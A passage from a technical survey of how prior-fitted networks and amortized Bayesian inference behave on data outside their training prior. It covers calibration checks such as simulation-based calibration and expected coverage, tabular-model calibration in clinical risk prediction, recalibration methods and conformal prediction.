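Aswadi and colleagues instead use rollouts to estimate the prior as well as the posterior, calculating the task from each completed sequence. Rollouts from an empty context give samples from the network's implicit prior. For the coin network, samples from rollouts that started after 5 heads in 32 tosses closely followed Beta(6, 28), and those from an empty context followed the uniform prior.

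They then repeated the earlier experiments on regression, on urns with 12 colours and on Markov chains with 10 states. A regression network trained on squared error outputs a single number, not a distribution to sample from, so they used one that gives probabilities for 256 ranges of the output. Each rollout adds 56 examples, and least squares then recovers the eight weights. Even if the network were exact, noise in a sequence of that length would cause an error of about 0.07 in each recovered weight, which is small compared with the prior's standard deviation of 1.

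The table shows the results with few training tasks, and the number of tasks at which Aswadi and colleagues examined transient generalization.

| Task family | Training tasks | Posterior for a context from a training task | Posterior for a context from a new task | Tasks in the transient case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 8 | Matches the finite-prior posterior | Matches neither posterior | 32 |
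| Urns | 8 | Matches the finite-prior posterior | Matches the finite-prior posterior | 32 |
| Markov chains | 4 | Matches the finite-prior posterior, less clearly | Similar result | 8 |

In all three families, the recovered prior was close to the finite training prior when there were few tasks. As the number of tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved from the posterior under the finite prior towards the posterior under the broader distribution. In the transient cases, it approached the broader posterior early in training and the finite-prior posterior later. The earlier findings therefore apply to the networks' implicit beliefs about the task as well as to their predictions.

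For urns with contexts of 16 balls, comparing the posteriors from rollouts showed the shift from memorizing to generalizing as the number of tasks increased, but comparing predictions did not.

The recovered prior is less informative when there are many tasks, because a large sample of regression vectors looks much like the normal distribution it came from. The recovered prior's distances to the two candidate priors are then hard to tell apart. The posteriors remain easier to distinguish, because a few examples can rule out most of the training vectors and leave a handful of separate points, while the posterior under the normal prior stays smooth.

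The mismatch for new regression tasks may arise because the network's beliefs differ from both candidate posteriors, or because its forecasts are too inconsistent for the rollouts to represent any posterior. Aswadi and colleagues did not check the conditions that would distinguish these explanations, and they know of no practical test for doing so. When the samples match a known posterior, the match is evidence that the method worked, but no such check is available for a network whose prior is unknown. The experiments also use only one random seed per task family, so they don't show how much the recovered beliefs vary between training runs.

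## Predictions on data the training prior does not cover

People use trained networks on data that the training program did not generate. These data may be rare under the training prior, come from a task missing from the prior, or be impossible under it, and each case affects the forecast differently.

### Rare data, missing tasks and impossible data

Suppose a network is trained to predict coin tosses, and its training prior contains only the biases 0.2 and 0.8, with equal probability. Only about one training sequence in 9,000 has 16 heads in its first 32 tosses. The exact forecast after those tosses is still defined, at 0.5, but an error there adds almost nothing to the training loss.

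This prior allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, so it doesn't cover a coin with a bias of 0.4. Every toss sequence is possible under both allowed biases, so the exact Bayesian forecast is still defined, but it is always a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.8. As tosses accumulate, the forecast settles at 0.2, the closer of the two. It then loses 0.151 bits per toss more than a predictor that uses the true bias, and further tosses don't reduce this loss.

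If the prior contains only coins with two heads and coins with two tails, a context with one head and one tail has probability zero under both. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, so there is no exact forecast. The network still outputs a probability, but its training included no such context, so the output depends on how the architecture and learned weights extrapolate.

A single dataset is often not enough to show that its task is missing from the prior. Under the prior with biases 0.2 and 0.8, 16 heads in 32 tosses could be an unusual result from a coin in the prior or an ordinary result from a fair coin, which the prior excludes. The exact forecast for heads on the next toss is 0.5 in both cases. One more head raises it to 0.68, which is right on average for the coins in the prior but much too high for a fair coin.

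### Five parts of the loss in use

Hülskamp and colleagues compare a PFN's average log loss on the tasks people use it for with the loss of a predictor that has each task's true probabilities. Let λ be the share of these tasks that the training prior could produce if some of its tasks became more common and others less so. The PFN's extra loss is then

coverage + λ (amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) off-support.

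Suppose the training prior again has biases 0.2 and 0.8. In use, three quarters of the coins have a bias of 0.2 and one quarter have 0.4, so λ is 0.75. The network's extra loss is 0.016 bits on coins with bias 0.2 and 0.024 bits on those with 0.8, an average of 0.020, compared with 0.015 for the exact predictor. For coins with bias 0.4, the network outputs 0.3.

| Term | What it measures | Can it be negative? | Contribution in the example (bits) |
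|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | KL divergence from each real task to the closest task in the prior | No | 0.038 |
| Amortization | The network's divergence from the exact PPD, averaged over the training prior | No | 0.004 |
| Context | The exact predictor's loss from having limited data | No | 0.011 |
| Transport | Whether the network does worse on the prior's tasks that are common in use | Yes | −0.003 |
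| Off-support | The network's loss on missing tasks, minus the loss from forecasting with the closest task in the prior | Yes | −0.030 |

For a coin with a true bias of 0.4, the closest bias the training prior allows is 0.2. Predicting 0.2 adds 0.151 bits of expected loss per toss compared with predicting 0.4. The network predicts 0.3, which adds only 0.033 bits, so its off-support term is negative.

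The transport term is the covariance, under the training prior, between how much more common each task is in use than in training and the network's extra loss on that task. It can be nonzero even for the exact predictor, because some tasks take more data to identify than others. In the example it is negative because the network does better on the coins with bias 0.2.

Pretraining controls only the amortization error. The transport and off-support terms also depend on the network, but the training loss can't target them unless the tasks people will bring are known in advance. Reducing the amortization error can therefore raise the loss on those tasks. In the example, the network loses 0.020 bits in total, but a perfect copy of the exact predictor would output about 0.2 for the coins with bias 0.4 and lose 0.049 bits.

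Hülskamp and colleagues say nobody has yet measured the coverage, transport and off-support terms for PFNs. One obstacle is that λ is hard to interpret for a continuous prior. Under the uniform prior, any single bias has probability zero, so λ is 0 for every fixed list of real coins, even though the prior covers them all. The off-support term also combines missing tasks with context sizes outside the training range. The exact forecast still exists for a missing task, such as the coin with bias 0.4, and is undefined only when the data are impossible under the prior.

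### Rescaled features

To test rare inputs, Hülskamp and colleagues used their prior with four normally distributed features and labels from a small random neural network. They multiplied every feature by 1.5, 2 or 3 and then generated the labels as before. The exact posterior predictive distribution has the same formula, so MCMC can still approximate it.

Multiplying the rows by 1.5 is a mild change, since about one training row in 16 lies as far from the centre as a typical rescaled row. With a factor of 3, only about one training row in 3.5 million is that far out.

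The PFN's gap in log loss from the MCMC reference grew with the factor at every context size from 64 rows up. At 4,096 rows, this gap exceeded the reference's extra loss over a predictor that has the true weights, so most of the PFN's extra loss over that predictor came from the network's error, not from uncertainty about the task. The choice of row counts in training also mattered more than it had on ordinary features, where it made little difference.

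### Permuted labels and changing sources

Feder and Urbanke tested tasks missing from the training prior with their known-encoding source, in which each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of numbers that change independently. They shuffled the token labels at random once per test sequence. Every such sequence is still possible under the training prior, but the exact predictor continues to decode tokens with the original token-to-pair table, under which the two numbers no longer change independently.

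Let U and V be the two decoded numbers and U′ and V′ the next two. With unlimited data, the exact predictor's regret approaches

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where H is entropy in bits. The first two terms are the loss of the best forecast that treats the numbers separately, and the last is the loss of a predictor that has the true source. For the more uneven of the two settings they tested, the average is 5.345 − 3.108 = 2.237 bits. A uniform guess among 64 tokens has a loss of 6 bits, so after unlimited data the exact predictor does only slightly better than guessing.

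In a second test, one or both numbers switched to a new transition table after 256 tokens, without any signal to the predictors. The exact predictor assumes that the source never changes, so it keeps giving the old transitions full weight. The table shows the regret in bits after 1,024 tokens.

| Test source | Exact predictor | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Permuted labels | 2.299 | 2.309 |
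| One new transition table | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Two new transition tables | 0.417 | 0.416 |

The network therefore makes almost the same mistakes as the exact predictor. The KL divergence between their forecasts was below 0.005 bits in all these tests, which is stronger evidence of this than similar losses are.

Theory also predicts that two new tables add exactly twice as much regret as one. Two tables added 0.350 bits to the network's regret, compared with the predicted 0.345. This is weaker evidence of exact Bayesian prediction because, as Feder and Urbanke point out, the added regret would also double for any predictor that treats the two numbers separately and in the same way.

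Agreement was worse earlier in the permuted sequences. After 32 tokens, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits higher than the exact predictor's, and the four-layer networks' was about 0.062 bits higher. The KL divergence between the networks' forecasts and the exact forecast was much smaller, at 0.072 bits for two layers and 0.014 for four. The two measures can differ here because the tokens no longer follow the exact forecast, so the log-loss identity doesn't apply.

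Feder and Urbanke found a counterexample with the network trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. They tested it on sequences whose bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. After another 100 tosses, a typical sequence has 106 heads and 122 tails, so the exact posterior still favours 0.2 by about 4 billion to one. The network's regret at that point was 0.174 bits lower than the exact predictor's. On coins with a fixed bias of 0.4, the network's regret after 256 tosses was 0.130 bits, compared with 0.151 for the exact predictor.

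A count of 106 heads in 228 tosses is possible under the training prior, but fewer than one training sequence in 10¹⁸ would have it, so in practice the network gets no more training on such data than on impossible data. The network trained on the uniform prior, which makes all counts equally common, stayed within 0.009 bits of the exact predictor on the same sequences. The permuted sequences may cause less trouble because each decoded number, taken separately, still has transition counts much like those in training.

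### Reaching new regions of task space

Networks can also do much better than the exact predictor on tasks missing from the training prior. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained 12 transformers on linear regression with ten weights. Every training task was a weight vector of length 1 within a certain angle of a fixed direction, like the points on a globe within a certain distance of the north pole. The angle ranged from 15° to 180° across the networks, and 180° covers the whole sphere.

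With noise-free outputs, networks trained on angles below about 120° did well only on tasks from their training region. Networks trained on larger angles did about equally well on tasks from every region, including near the opposite pole. With a noise variance of 0.25, this change occurred at about 135°.

The exact Bayesian predictor can't accurately predict data from tasks outside the training region. Without noise, the 49 examples before the final prediction determine the ten weights, so data from such a task are impossible under the prior and the exact forecast doesn't exist. Goddard and colleagues use the closest weight vector in the training region as the Bayesian answer. With noise, the data are possible, but the exact estimate is an average of weight vectors in the training region. If the region extends to 135° and the true task lies at 175°, the squared error of that average is at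 least 0.08 above the noise, however many examples there are.

The networks needed training on almost the whole space of tasks before they generalized to the rest. The remaining region is smaller than it appears from the angles, because in ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator. Tasks within 120° of the pole cover about 94% of the surface, and those within 135° cover more than 99%.

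The number of tasks also matters. In another 480 networks, Goddard and colleagues varied both the angle and the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Some networks memorized their training tasks, some handled new tasks only within the training region, and some handled the whole sphere. A wide region was not enough if it contained too few tasks. The task-diversity threshold of Raventós and colleagues concerns only the number of tasks, because they drew new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks.

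With short contexts, networks trained on narrow regions beat ordinary least squares within those regions because they used the information in the prior. Networks that worked everywhere did about as well as least squares.

### Supplying a new prior in the context

Retraining is the usual way to change a PFN's prior. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, instead specify the prior through examples in the context. The context starts with 20 complete datasets, followed by the dataset of interest, and all their tasks come from the same prior. During training, the prior changes from one sequence to the next, so the network has to infer it from the 20 datasets.

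In the linear regression test, each task has eight weights, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean μ. In training, μ is drawn uniformly between −8 and 8. The exact calculation averages over μ and the weights, and Zhu and colleagues approximated it with MCMC. The first 20 datasets contain information about 160 weights, enough to determine μ to within about 0.08.

When μ was within the training range, the network's forecasts nearly matched those of an exact predictor given the true μ, whatever the size of the final dataset. When μ was outside the range and the final dataset was small, the network came closer to the correct forecast than MCMC did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network extrapolates to new priors.

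The MCMC method is at a disadvantage here because it uses the training range as its prior for μ. If the true mean is 10, its estimate of μ can't exceed 8, so before seeing any examples from the final dataset it predicts weights of about 8. The network did better by departing from the exact answer for its training distribution, as Goddard and colleagues' networks did. Its training covers many more priors than an ordinary PFN's, but exact Bayesian theory still doesn't support its forecasts for priors outside the training range.

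### When the simulator is wrong

Scientists who use simulation-based inference face the same problem when their simulator omits part of the real process. Schmitt and colleagues studied how to detect this kind of misspecification in amortized inference in a 2023 paper. One approach is to compare the distribution of real datasets with that of simulated ones.

O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) point out in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* that a single observation gives only weak evidence of a mismatch between simulated and real data. For example, under the uniform prior, all head counts in 32 tosses are equally likely, so no single count is suspicious. But if hundreds of real coins all have a bias of 0.4, their counts cluster around 13, while the simulated counts spread evenly from 0 to 32.

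Some errors cannot be detected from the data. If the recording device swaps heads and tails, for example, the simulated and recorded counts have the same distribution under the uniform prior, but the inferred bias of a coin will be 0.2 when the true bias is 0.8. Forecasts of future recordings would still be correct, so this error matters only to someone who wants to know the bias itself.

#### Self-consistency training

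Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, train the network on real observations as well as simulations. The true parameters behind the real observations are unknown, so the usual loss doesn't apply. Their method uses a rearrangement of Bayes' rule for parameters θ and data x:

p(x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x).

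The left side doesn't contain θ, so the ratio on the right side must be the same for every θ. For 5 heads in 32 tosses, the exact posterior is Beta(6, 28), and the ratio is constant. If a network outputs Beta(7, 27) instead, the ratio is proportional to (1 − θ)/θ, which is 9 at θ = 0.1 and 3 at θ = 0.25. The additional training loss is the variance of the logarithm of this ratio, with θ drawn from the network's own posterior.

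Like the ordinary loss, this loss is lowest at the exact posterior of the stated model, so the two don't conflict. This loss needs a formula for the likelihood. If a network estimates the likelihood too, the two estimates can satisfy the equation and still be useless, for example if the posterior estimate is always the prior and the likelihood estimate is a constant. The ordinary loss then has to rule out such solutions.

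Mishra and colleagues tested the method on a ten-dimensional normal distribution with an unknown mean. The prior for each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. They used 1,024 simulations and 32 unlabelled observations centred at 3 in every coordinate.

The ordinary network's posterior shrank to almost zero width when the observed values were around 2. Such data are not very rare, since about 3% of simulated datasets lie at least as far from the centre. With the additional loss, the posterior was nearly exact there and for values well beyond 3. Four unlabelled observations were enough for a clear improvement. The additional loss still helped in 100 dimensions or with a learned likelihood, but the errors were larger.

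They also applied it to air passenger numbers for 15 European countries, using 1,024 simulations and real data from eight countries for the additional loss. The posteriors closely matched MCMC for all but one country, while the ordinary network was far off for many.

#### Exact answers from a wrong model

O'Callaghan and colleagues found that self-consistency training left posteriors badly overconfident on their four problems. The table shows their coverage score, which is 0 for a calibrated posterior, negative for an overconfident one and positive for an underconfident one.

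| Problem | What the training simulations got wrong | Ordinary network | Self-consistency | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour growth | Cells missing from tumour cores | −0.44 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | Weekend reporting delays | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | Noise of 20%, not 5% | −0.45 | −0.41 | 0.19 |
| Star spectra | Stars from another population | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

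Mishra and colleagues mostly compare posteriors with the exact posterior of the stated model, while O'Callaghan and colleagues check whether posteriors contain the true parameters. If the stated model is wrong, even the exact posterior can fail to contain them.

If the model assumes too little noise, for example, its exact posterior is too narrow, and a network that matches it perfectly is just as overconfident. O'Callaghan and colleagues also used a learned likelihood for self-consistency training, and Mishra and colleagues found such training less accurate when the likelihood is learned.

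The learned error model in the last column instead changes the stated model by adding normally distributed noise to the simulator's output. The noise covariance can depend on the parameters. O'Callaghan and colleagues fitted this noise and the posterior network together to 10,000 unlabelled observations. They then trained the posterior network further on simulations with the noise added.

The method works only if noise of this form can represent what the simulator leaves out. It also needs more than about 100 real observations, and it is slightly underconfident when the simulator is correct. Scientists can't tell from unlabelled data which correction is right, so they have to choose the form of the error model from what they know about the problem.

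### Real tables

For tabular PFNs, the simulator is the program that generates synthetic tables, and nobody expects it to match real data exactly. Several groups, including Davies and colleagues in *Mind the Gap?* (2026), have tried to use the distance between a synthetic prior's tables and real ones to predict how useful the prior will be. Hülskamp and colleagues report that these attempts have had limited success.

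Their decomposition suggests that this is because a single distance combines the coverage, transport and off-support terms. In the coin example, adding coins with bias 0.4 to the prior would remove the coverage error, but making coins with bias 0.2 more common in training would not.

Many real tables also violate the assumption that all rows come from the same distribution. Purucker and colleagues (2026) collected such datasets in the BeyondArena benchmark. Some have a temporal split, where the context comes from an earlier period than the rows to predict. Others are grouped, for example with several measurements per patient. With a temporal split, a PFN that treats all rows alike may give old rows too much weight, as the exact predictor did when Feder and Urbanke changed the source.

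Hülskamp and colleagues expected their eight full-size TabICLv2 networks to disagree more on data outside the training prior, because training doesn't constrain the networks on such data. To test this, they compared disagreement on 30 TabArena datasets within the training limits on features, rows and classes with disagreement on 38 BeyondArena datasets that exceeded a limit or had a temporal or grouped split.

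| | TabArena, within the limits | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| Median Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.0016 | 0.0062 |
| Median disagreement rate | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Median number of features | 20 | 152 |
| Median number of training rows | 3,637 | 30,625 |

The difference in divergence is statistically significant (p = 0.00014), but the difference in disagreement rate is not (p = 0.06). The comparison can't separate the effects of time and grouping from those of size, because 33 of the 38 BeyondArena datasets exceed at least one size limit. The TabArena datasets may also lie outside the prior, since even a table with 20 features and 3,000 rows can have a structure that the generator never produces.

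The smaller TabICLv2 networks disagreed less on the real tables in TabArena than on synthetic tables from their own prior, possibly because many real tables are easier to predict. Low disagreement therefore doesn't show that a table lies within the prior. Even outside the prior, the expected log loss of the networks' averaged forecast is never higher than the average of their individual expected log losses.

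## What calibration shows and what it leaves open

Anyone with enough labelled cases can check a network's calibration on real tables, but a calibrated network's predictions can still be far from the exact posterior predictive distribution (PPD).

### Calibrated forecasts far from the exact answer

If a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, a forecaster that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 is calibrated. The same forecaster is also calibrated under a uniform prior. But after five heads in a row, 0.8 is 4⁵ = 1,024 times as probable as 0.2, and the exact Bayesian forecast is 0.799. The constant forecast's expected loss on the next flip is then 0.277 bits higher than the exact forecast's.

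A forecaster that uses some of the data can have the same fault. Suppose it uses only the latest toss and gives heads a probability of 0.68 after a head and 0.32 after a tail. These are the exact probabilities given that one toss, so events it gives a probability of 0.68 happen 68% of the time. But it still outputs 0.68 after five heads in a row. Any forecaster that gives the exact probabilities based on part of the context is calibrated, even if it ignores the rest.

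The amortization error splits accordingly. Let p be the exact forecast, q the network's forecast, and c the frequency of heads over all contexts in which the network outputs q. Then

E[KL(p ‖ q)] = E[KL(c ‖ q)] + E[KL(p ‖ c)].

The term with c and q is miscalibration, which we can estimate from outcomes. The term with p and c is the loss from giving the same forecast in contexts where the correct forecasts differ, and no calibration check can detect it. For example, a forecaster that outputs 0.9 after a head and 0.1 after a tail has an amortization error of 0.390 bits at toss 6. Changing its outputs to 0.68 and 0.32 removes the 0.262 bits of miscalibration and leaves the other 0.128 bits.

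*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term refinement error for all the loss that remains after perfect calibration, including the loss that even the exact forecast has.

### Calibrated over the prior, not for each task

The exact PPD is calibrated only on average over its own prior. If someone tosses only coins with a bias of 0.2, the exact forecast after a first head is still 0.68, but only 20% of the next tosses land heads. If nine coins in ten have a bias of 0.2, then 38% of them do. The calculation is correct in both cases, but the coins don't follow the prior it assumes.

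Intervals behave the same way. Suppose an unknown mean has a standard normal prior, and we measure it once with normal noise of variance 1. The exact 90% interval is half the measurement, plus or minus 1.16. It contains the true mean 90% of the time when the means are drawn from the prior. If the mean is instead fixed, the interval contains it 98% of the time at 0, 63% at 2, and only 25% at 3.

*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns against judging an inference method by one simulated dataset with a known answer. Poor coverage on an unusual task isn't evidence of amortization error, because the exact posterior would also have poor coverage there.

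### Simulation-based calibration

The standard check for posteriors averages over the prior deliberately. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe it as follows, here applied to a network that outputs a posterior for a coin's bias:

1. Draw a bias from the prior, for example 0.15.
2. Simulate a dataset with that bias, for example 5 heads in 32 tosses.
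3. Draw 99 biases from the network's posterior for that dataset.
4. Count how many of them are below the true bias. With the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28), the count is about 37 here.
5. Repeat with many new biases and plot a histogram of the counts, called ranks.

If the posterior is exact, the true bias and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution given the data. The true bias is then equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 99, so the histogram is flat apart from random variation.

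The shape of an uneven histogram helps identify the fault. Posteriors that are too narrow leave the true value outside the draws too often, so the histogram is high at both ends. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and posteriors that are too low produce too many high ranks. In one test, Talts and colleagues drew regression slopes from a prior with standard deviation 10 but fitted the model with a standard deviation of 1. The histogram over 10,000 simulated datasets was high at both ends, as expected. Correlated MCMC draws also cause spikes at the ends when nothing else is wrong, so the draws need thinning first.

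Small errors are harder to see in a histogram of ranks because the counts also vary by chance. With 1,000 datasets and 101 possible ranks, each rank should occur about 10 times, but counts from 3 to 19 are consistent with chance. For a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, a histogram from 1,000 datasets showed no clear problem with a fast approximate method, but a plot of the cumulative counts revealed a slight excess of low ranks.

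The check also misses a more basic failure, in which a network ignores the data and always returns the prior. The true bias and the draws then all come from the prior, so the network passes. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) shows that the check's sensitivity depends on the quantity ranked. For the coin, we could rank the probability that each bias gives to the observed tosses. A true bias usually gives its own 32 tosses a higher probability than about nine in ten draws from the prior do, so the ranks would cluster near the top and the network would fail the check.

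A posterior that fails a calibration check can still be closer to the exact posterior than one that passes. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, trained several networks on a simulator of a falling feather, with gravity and air resistance unknown. Neural posterior estimation, which learns the posterior density directly, clearly failed the check (p = 0.00003). Neural ratio estimation, which learns how much the data raise or lower the prior density, passed (p = 0.22). Yet the posterior that failed was closer to the exact one by 0.65 nats of average KL divergence. The check ranked only the product of gravity and air resistance, so the posterior that passed could have had large errors in each one separately.

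### Expected coverage

Expected coverage is a simpler check that uses the same simulated datasets. For each dataset, we find the smallest region that contains 90% of the network's posterior. We then count how often these regions contain the true parameters. The network is overconfident at that level if the regions contain them less than 90% of the time, and the literature calls it conservative otherwise. Delaunoy shows that this check is a special case of simulation-based calibration in which the ranked quantity is the network's own posterior density.

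A network that returns the prior for every dataset also passes the expected coverage test. Errors on different kinds of datasets can also cancel. If the 90% regions contain the true parameters for 80% of datasets of one kind and for all datasets of another, equally common kind, expected coverage is exactly 90%.

In *A crisis in simulation-based inference?* (2022), Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues applied the test to seven simulators, including models of an epidemic, a queue and colliding black holes. They trained on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. For each simulator and number of simulations, they trained five networks with each of two amortized methods, neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation, and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new datasets. They also tested five methods that work on one dataset at a time, repeating the whole procedure for each of 300 datasets.

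Every method was overconfident on at least one simulator. Overconfidence was generally worse with few simulations, but running many didn't guarantee good coverage. Amortized networks tended to be more conservative than methods that focus on a single dataset. Checking them took about 200 days of processor time per method, compared with 2,800 for the single-dataset methods.

These results are strong evidence that overconfidence is common, because they span many methods and problems and don't depend on the simulator being wrong. However, they involve at most three unknown parameters, and they measure coverage, not distance from the exact posterior.

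### Posteriors that err on the side of caution

Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence does more harm in science than excessive caution, because a credible region that is too small can rule out a correct theory, while one that is too large only fails to rule out a wrong one. This argument is weaker when someone has to act on the posterior, because needless uncertainty can also lead to a bad decision.

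The simplest remedy tested was an ensemble that averaged the posteriors of five separately trained networks. It consistently gave higher coverage than the average member. If each posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the members' means also have a standard deviation of 0.1, the averaged posterior is wider, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Some ensembles were still overconfident, and training each member on a resample of the simulations didn't always help.

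Another remedy changes the training loss. In neural ratio estimation, a classifier receives pairs of parameters and data and estimates the probability d that the data were generated from those parameters rather than drawn independently of them. The estimated posterior density is the prior density times d/(1 − d). An output of 0.9 multiplies the prior density by 9, and an output of 0.8 multiplies it by 4, so a less confident classifier gives a posterior closer to the prior.

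Balanced neural ratio estimation adds a penalty that pushes the classifier's average outputs on matching pairs and on independent pairs to sum to 1. The exact classifier meets this condition, so the penalty doesn't change the ideal answer. Delaunoy and colleagues prove that a classifier that meets the condition is, in a certain average sense, no more confident than the exact one, but they don't prove this for individual datasets.

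On six of the simulators, the balanced method was conservative with every number of simulations tested, averaged over five training runs, while the ordinary method was often overconfident with few simulations. The balanced posteriors contained less information about the parameters, though the difference shrank with more simulations. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every pair is also balanced and returns the prior. When Delaunoy and colleagues made the penalty very strong with only 1,024 simulations, the posteriors collapsed to the prior. This loss would not have been visible from coverage alone, so they also report the average log posterior density of the true parameters.

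### Tabular models on benchmark tables

On real data, the true probabilities are unknown, and most studies of tabular models report the expected calibration error. It is computed by sorting forecasts into bins and averaging the gaps between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

| Source | Data | Model | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mechanistic Study* | 49 classification datasets | TabPFN | 0.043 |
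| *A Mechanistic Study* | 49 classification datasets | TabICL | 0.042 |
| *TabTune* | TALENT | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.027 |
| *TabTune* | OpenML-CC18 | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.038 |
| *TabTune* | TabZilla | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.053 |

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) and *TabTune* (2025) report small calibration errors, but chance alone produces errors of this size on small test sets. If the predictions for 1,000 test rows fall evenly into ten bins between 0 and 1, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected calibration error of about 0.03. With 10,000 rows, the error is about 0.01.

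Calibration errors are more informative when methods are compared on the same data. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applied tabular transformers to features that other networks had extracted from images, text and audio. TabICLv2 had a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.037 for the best classical method. Good accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. When *A Mechanistic Study* replaced TabICL's output stage with a comparison to one prototype per class, accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 85.4%, but calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.463.

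### Tabular models on patients

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known risks to avoid the noise in observed outcomes. The main simulations used eight predictors, four kinds of relationship between predictors and outcome, event rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and contexts of 200 to 3,000 patients. The comparison method was a form of logistic regression designed for rare events.

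The tabular models helped most when there were few patients. With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, the regression's median calibration slope was 0.72 to 0.75, so its forecasts were much too extreme. TabICLv2's slope was 0.83 to 0.85, even though 200 rows is below its recommended minimum. TabPFN-3.5's forecasts were, if anything, slightly too moderate.

Ebrahim counted how often a model's average risk, calibration intercept and slope were all close to their ideal values with 3,000 patients, across four kinds of relationship.

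| Event rate | Regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

Much of TabICLv2's problem comes from its default temperature of 0.9. Dividing the log odds by 0.9 turns a forecast of 20% into 17.6% and one of 3% into 2.1%. With a temperature of 1, its share at the 10% event rate rose to between 62% and 71%. A network could match the PPD perfectly before temperature scaling and still give miscalibrated risks after it.

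For the other column, Ebrahim compared each forecast with the patient's true risk. Even the exact Bayesian predictor can only estimate that risk from 3,000 patients, so the failures there don't show that the networks are far from the posterior predictive distribution (PPD).

Ebrahim also used four real clinical datasets, in an analysis labelled exploratory because it departed from the registered plan. For deaths within 14 days of a stroke, the average gap between TabPFN-3.5's forecasts and a smoothed curve of the outcomes was 0.024 smaller than the regression's with 200 patients. With 3,000 patients, the two models' gaps were almost the same.

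No model stayed well calibrated when the event rate differed between the context and test data. In the stroke data, 80% of the patients in the context had died or become dependent after six months, compared with 55% of those in the test data. In the sepsis data, the death rate rose from 4.9% in the context to 19% in the test data. The average gaps were 0.20 to 0.22 for stroke and 0.12 to 0.14 for sepsis, and more context data didn't help.

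### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects such errors by learning a function from a model's stated probabilities to better ones, using labelled cases that the model hasn't seen. Logistic recalibration fits two numbers, a and b, in

log odds of the new forecast = a + b × log odds of the old forecast.

With a = −1.2 and b = 1, a forecast of 80% becomes 55%, which is about the correction needed for the stroke data. Refitting on 500 local patients reduced the average gaps to 0.014–0.023 for stroke and 0.025–0.033 for sepsis.

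Recalibration needs enough local cases from the same population as the future ones. In one of Ebrahim's simulations with 500 patients in the context, recalibrating TabPFN-3.5 on 100 more raised its average error from 0.015 to 0.035. When the context held 3,000 patients from the right population, recalibrating on 500 also made most models slightly worse.

Statistical tests aren't a reliable way to decide when to stop recalibrating a model. When the average error was 0.01, the best tests that use only forecasts and outcomes detected it about 40% of the time. Among models that failed a test before recalibration and passed one afterwards, only about half were adequately calibrated.

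Berta and colleagues compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. They scored each method by how much it changed the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. This score also worsens when recalibration discards useful information. On 314 experiments with modern tabular models, three smooth methods beat more than 70% of their competitors on average, while the original forecasts beat fewer than half. Methods that sort forecasts into bins lowered the expected calibration error but often made the forecasts worse overall.

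On the BeyondArena tables, *Beyond IID* (2026) found that recalibration improved the log loss of most models but worsened the results of TabPFN-2.6 and one other network. Even when recalibration helps, it can't separate cases that received the same forecast. If a model forecasts a 20% risk for two equally large groups of patients whose actual risks are 10% and 30%, its forecasts are already calibrated, so recalibration doesn't change them.

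For posteriors over parameters, Hermans and colleagues suggest adjusting the nominal level of the credible region. If a network's 90% regions contain the true parameters 80% of the time and its 96% regions contain them 90% of the time, a user who wants 90% coverage can report the 96% region. This correction also gives the right coverage only on average over the prior.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives intervals with guaranteed coverage, even if the posterior is wrong and the model is poorly calibrated. In its simplest form, we set aside 99 labelled cases, compute the absolute error of the model's prediction for each, and find the 90th smallest error. The interval for a new case is the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

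The guarantee comes from the same kind of ranking as simulation-based calibration. If the new case and the 99 others are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, ignoring ties. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest even if the model is bad, though a bad model's large errors make the intervals wide.

This guarantee holds whatever distribution the cases come from, so it doesn't depend on a prior over tasks. But the 90% coverage is an average over cases. Suppose half of the patients have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1 and the other half have errors with standard deviation 3. An interval of plus or minus 3.85 has 90% coverage overall, but almost 100% for the first half and 80% for the second. The guarantee also averages over the choice of the 99 cases. For one particular choice, the actual coverage typically differs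 from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

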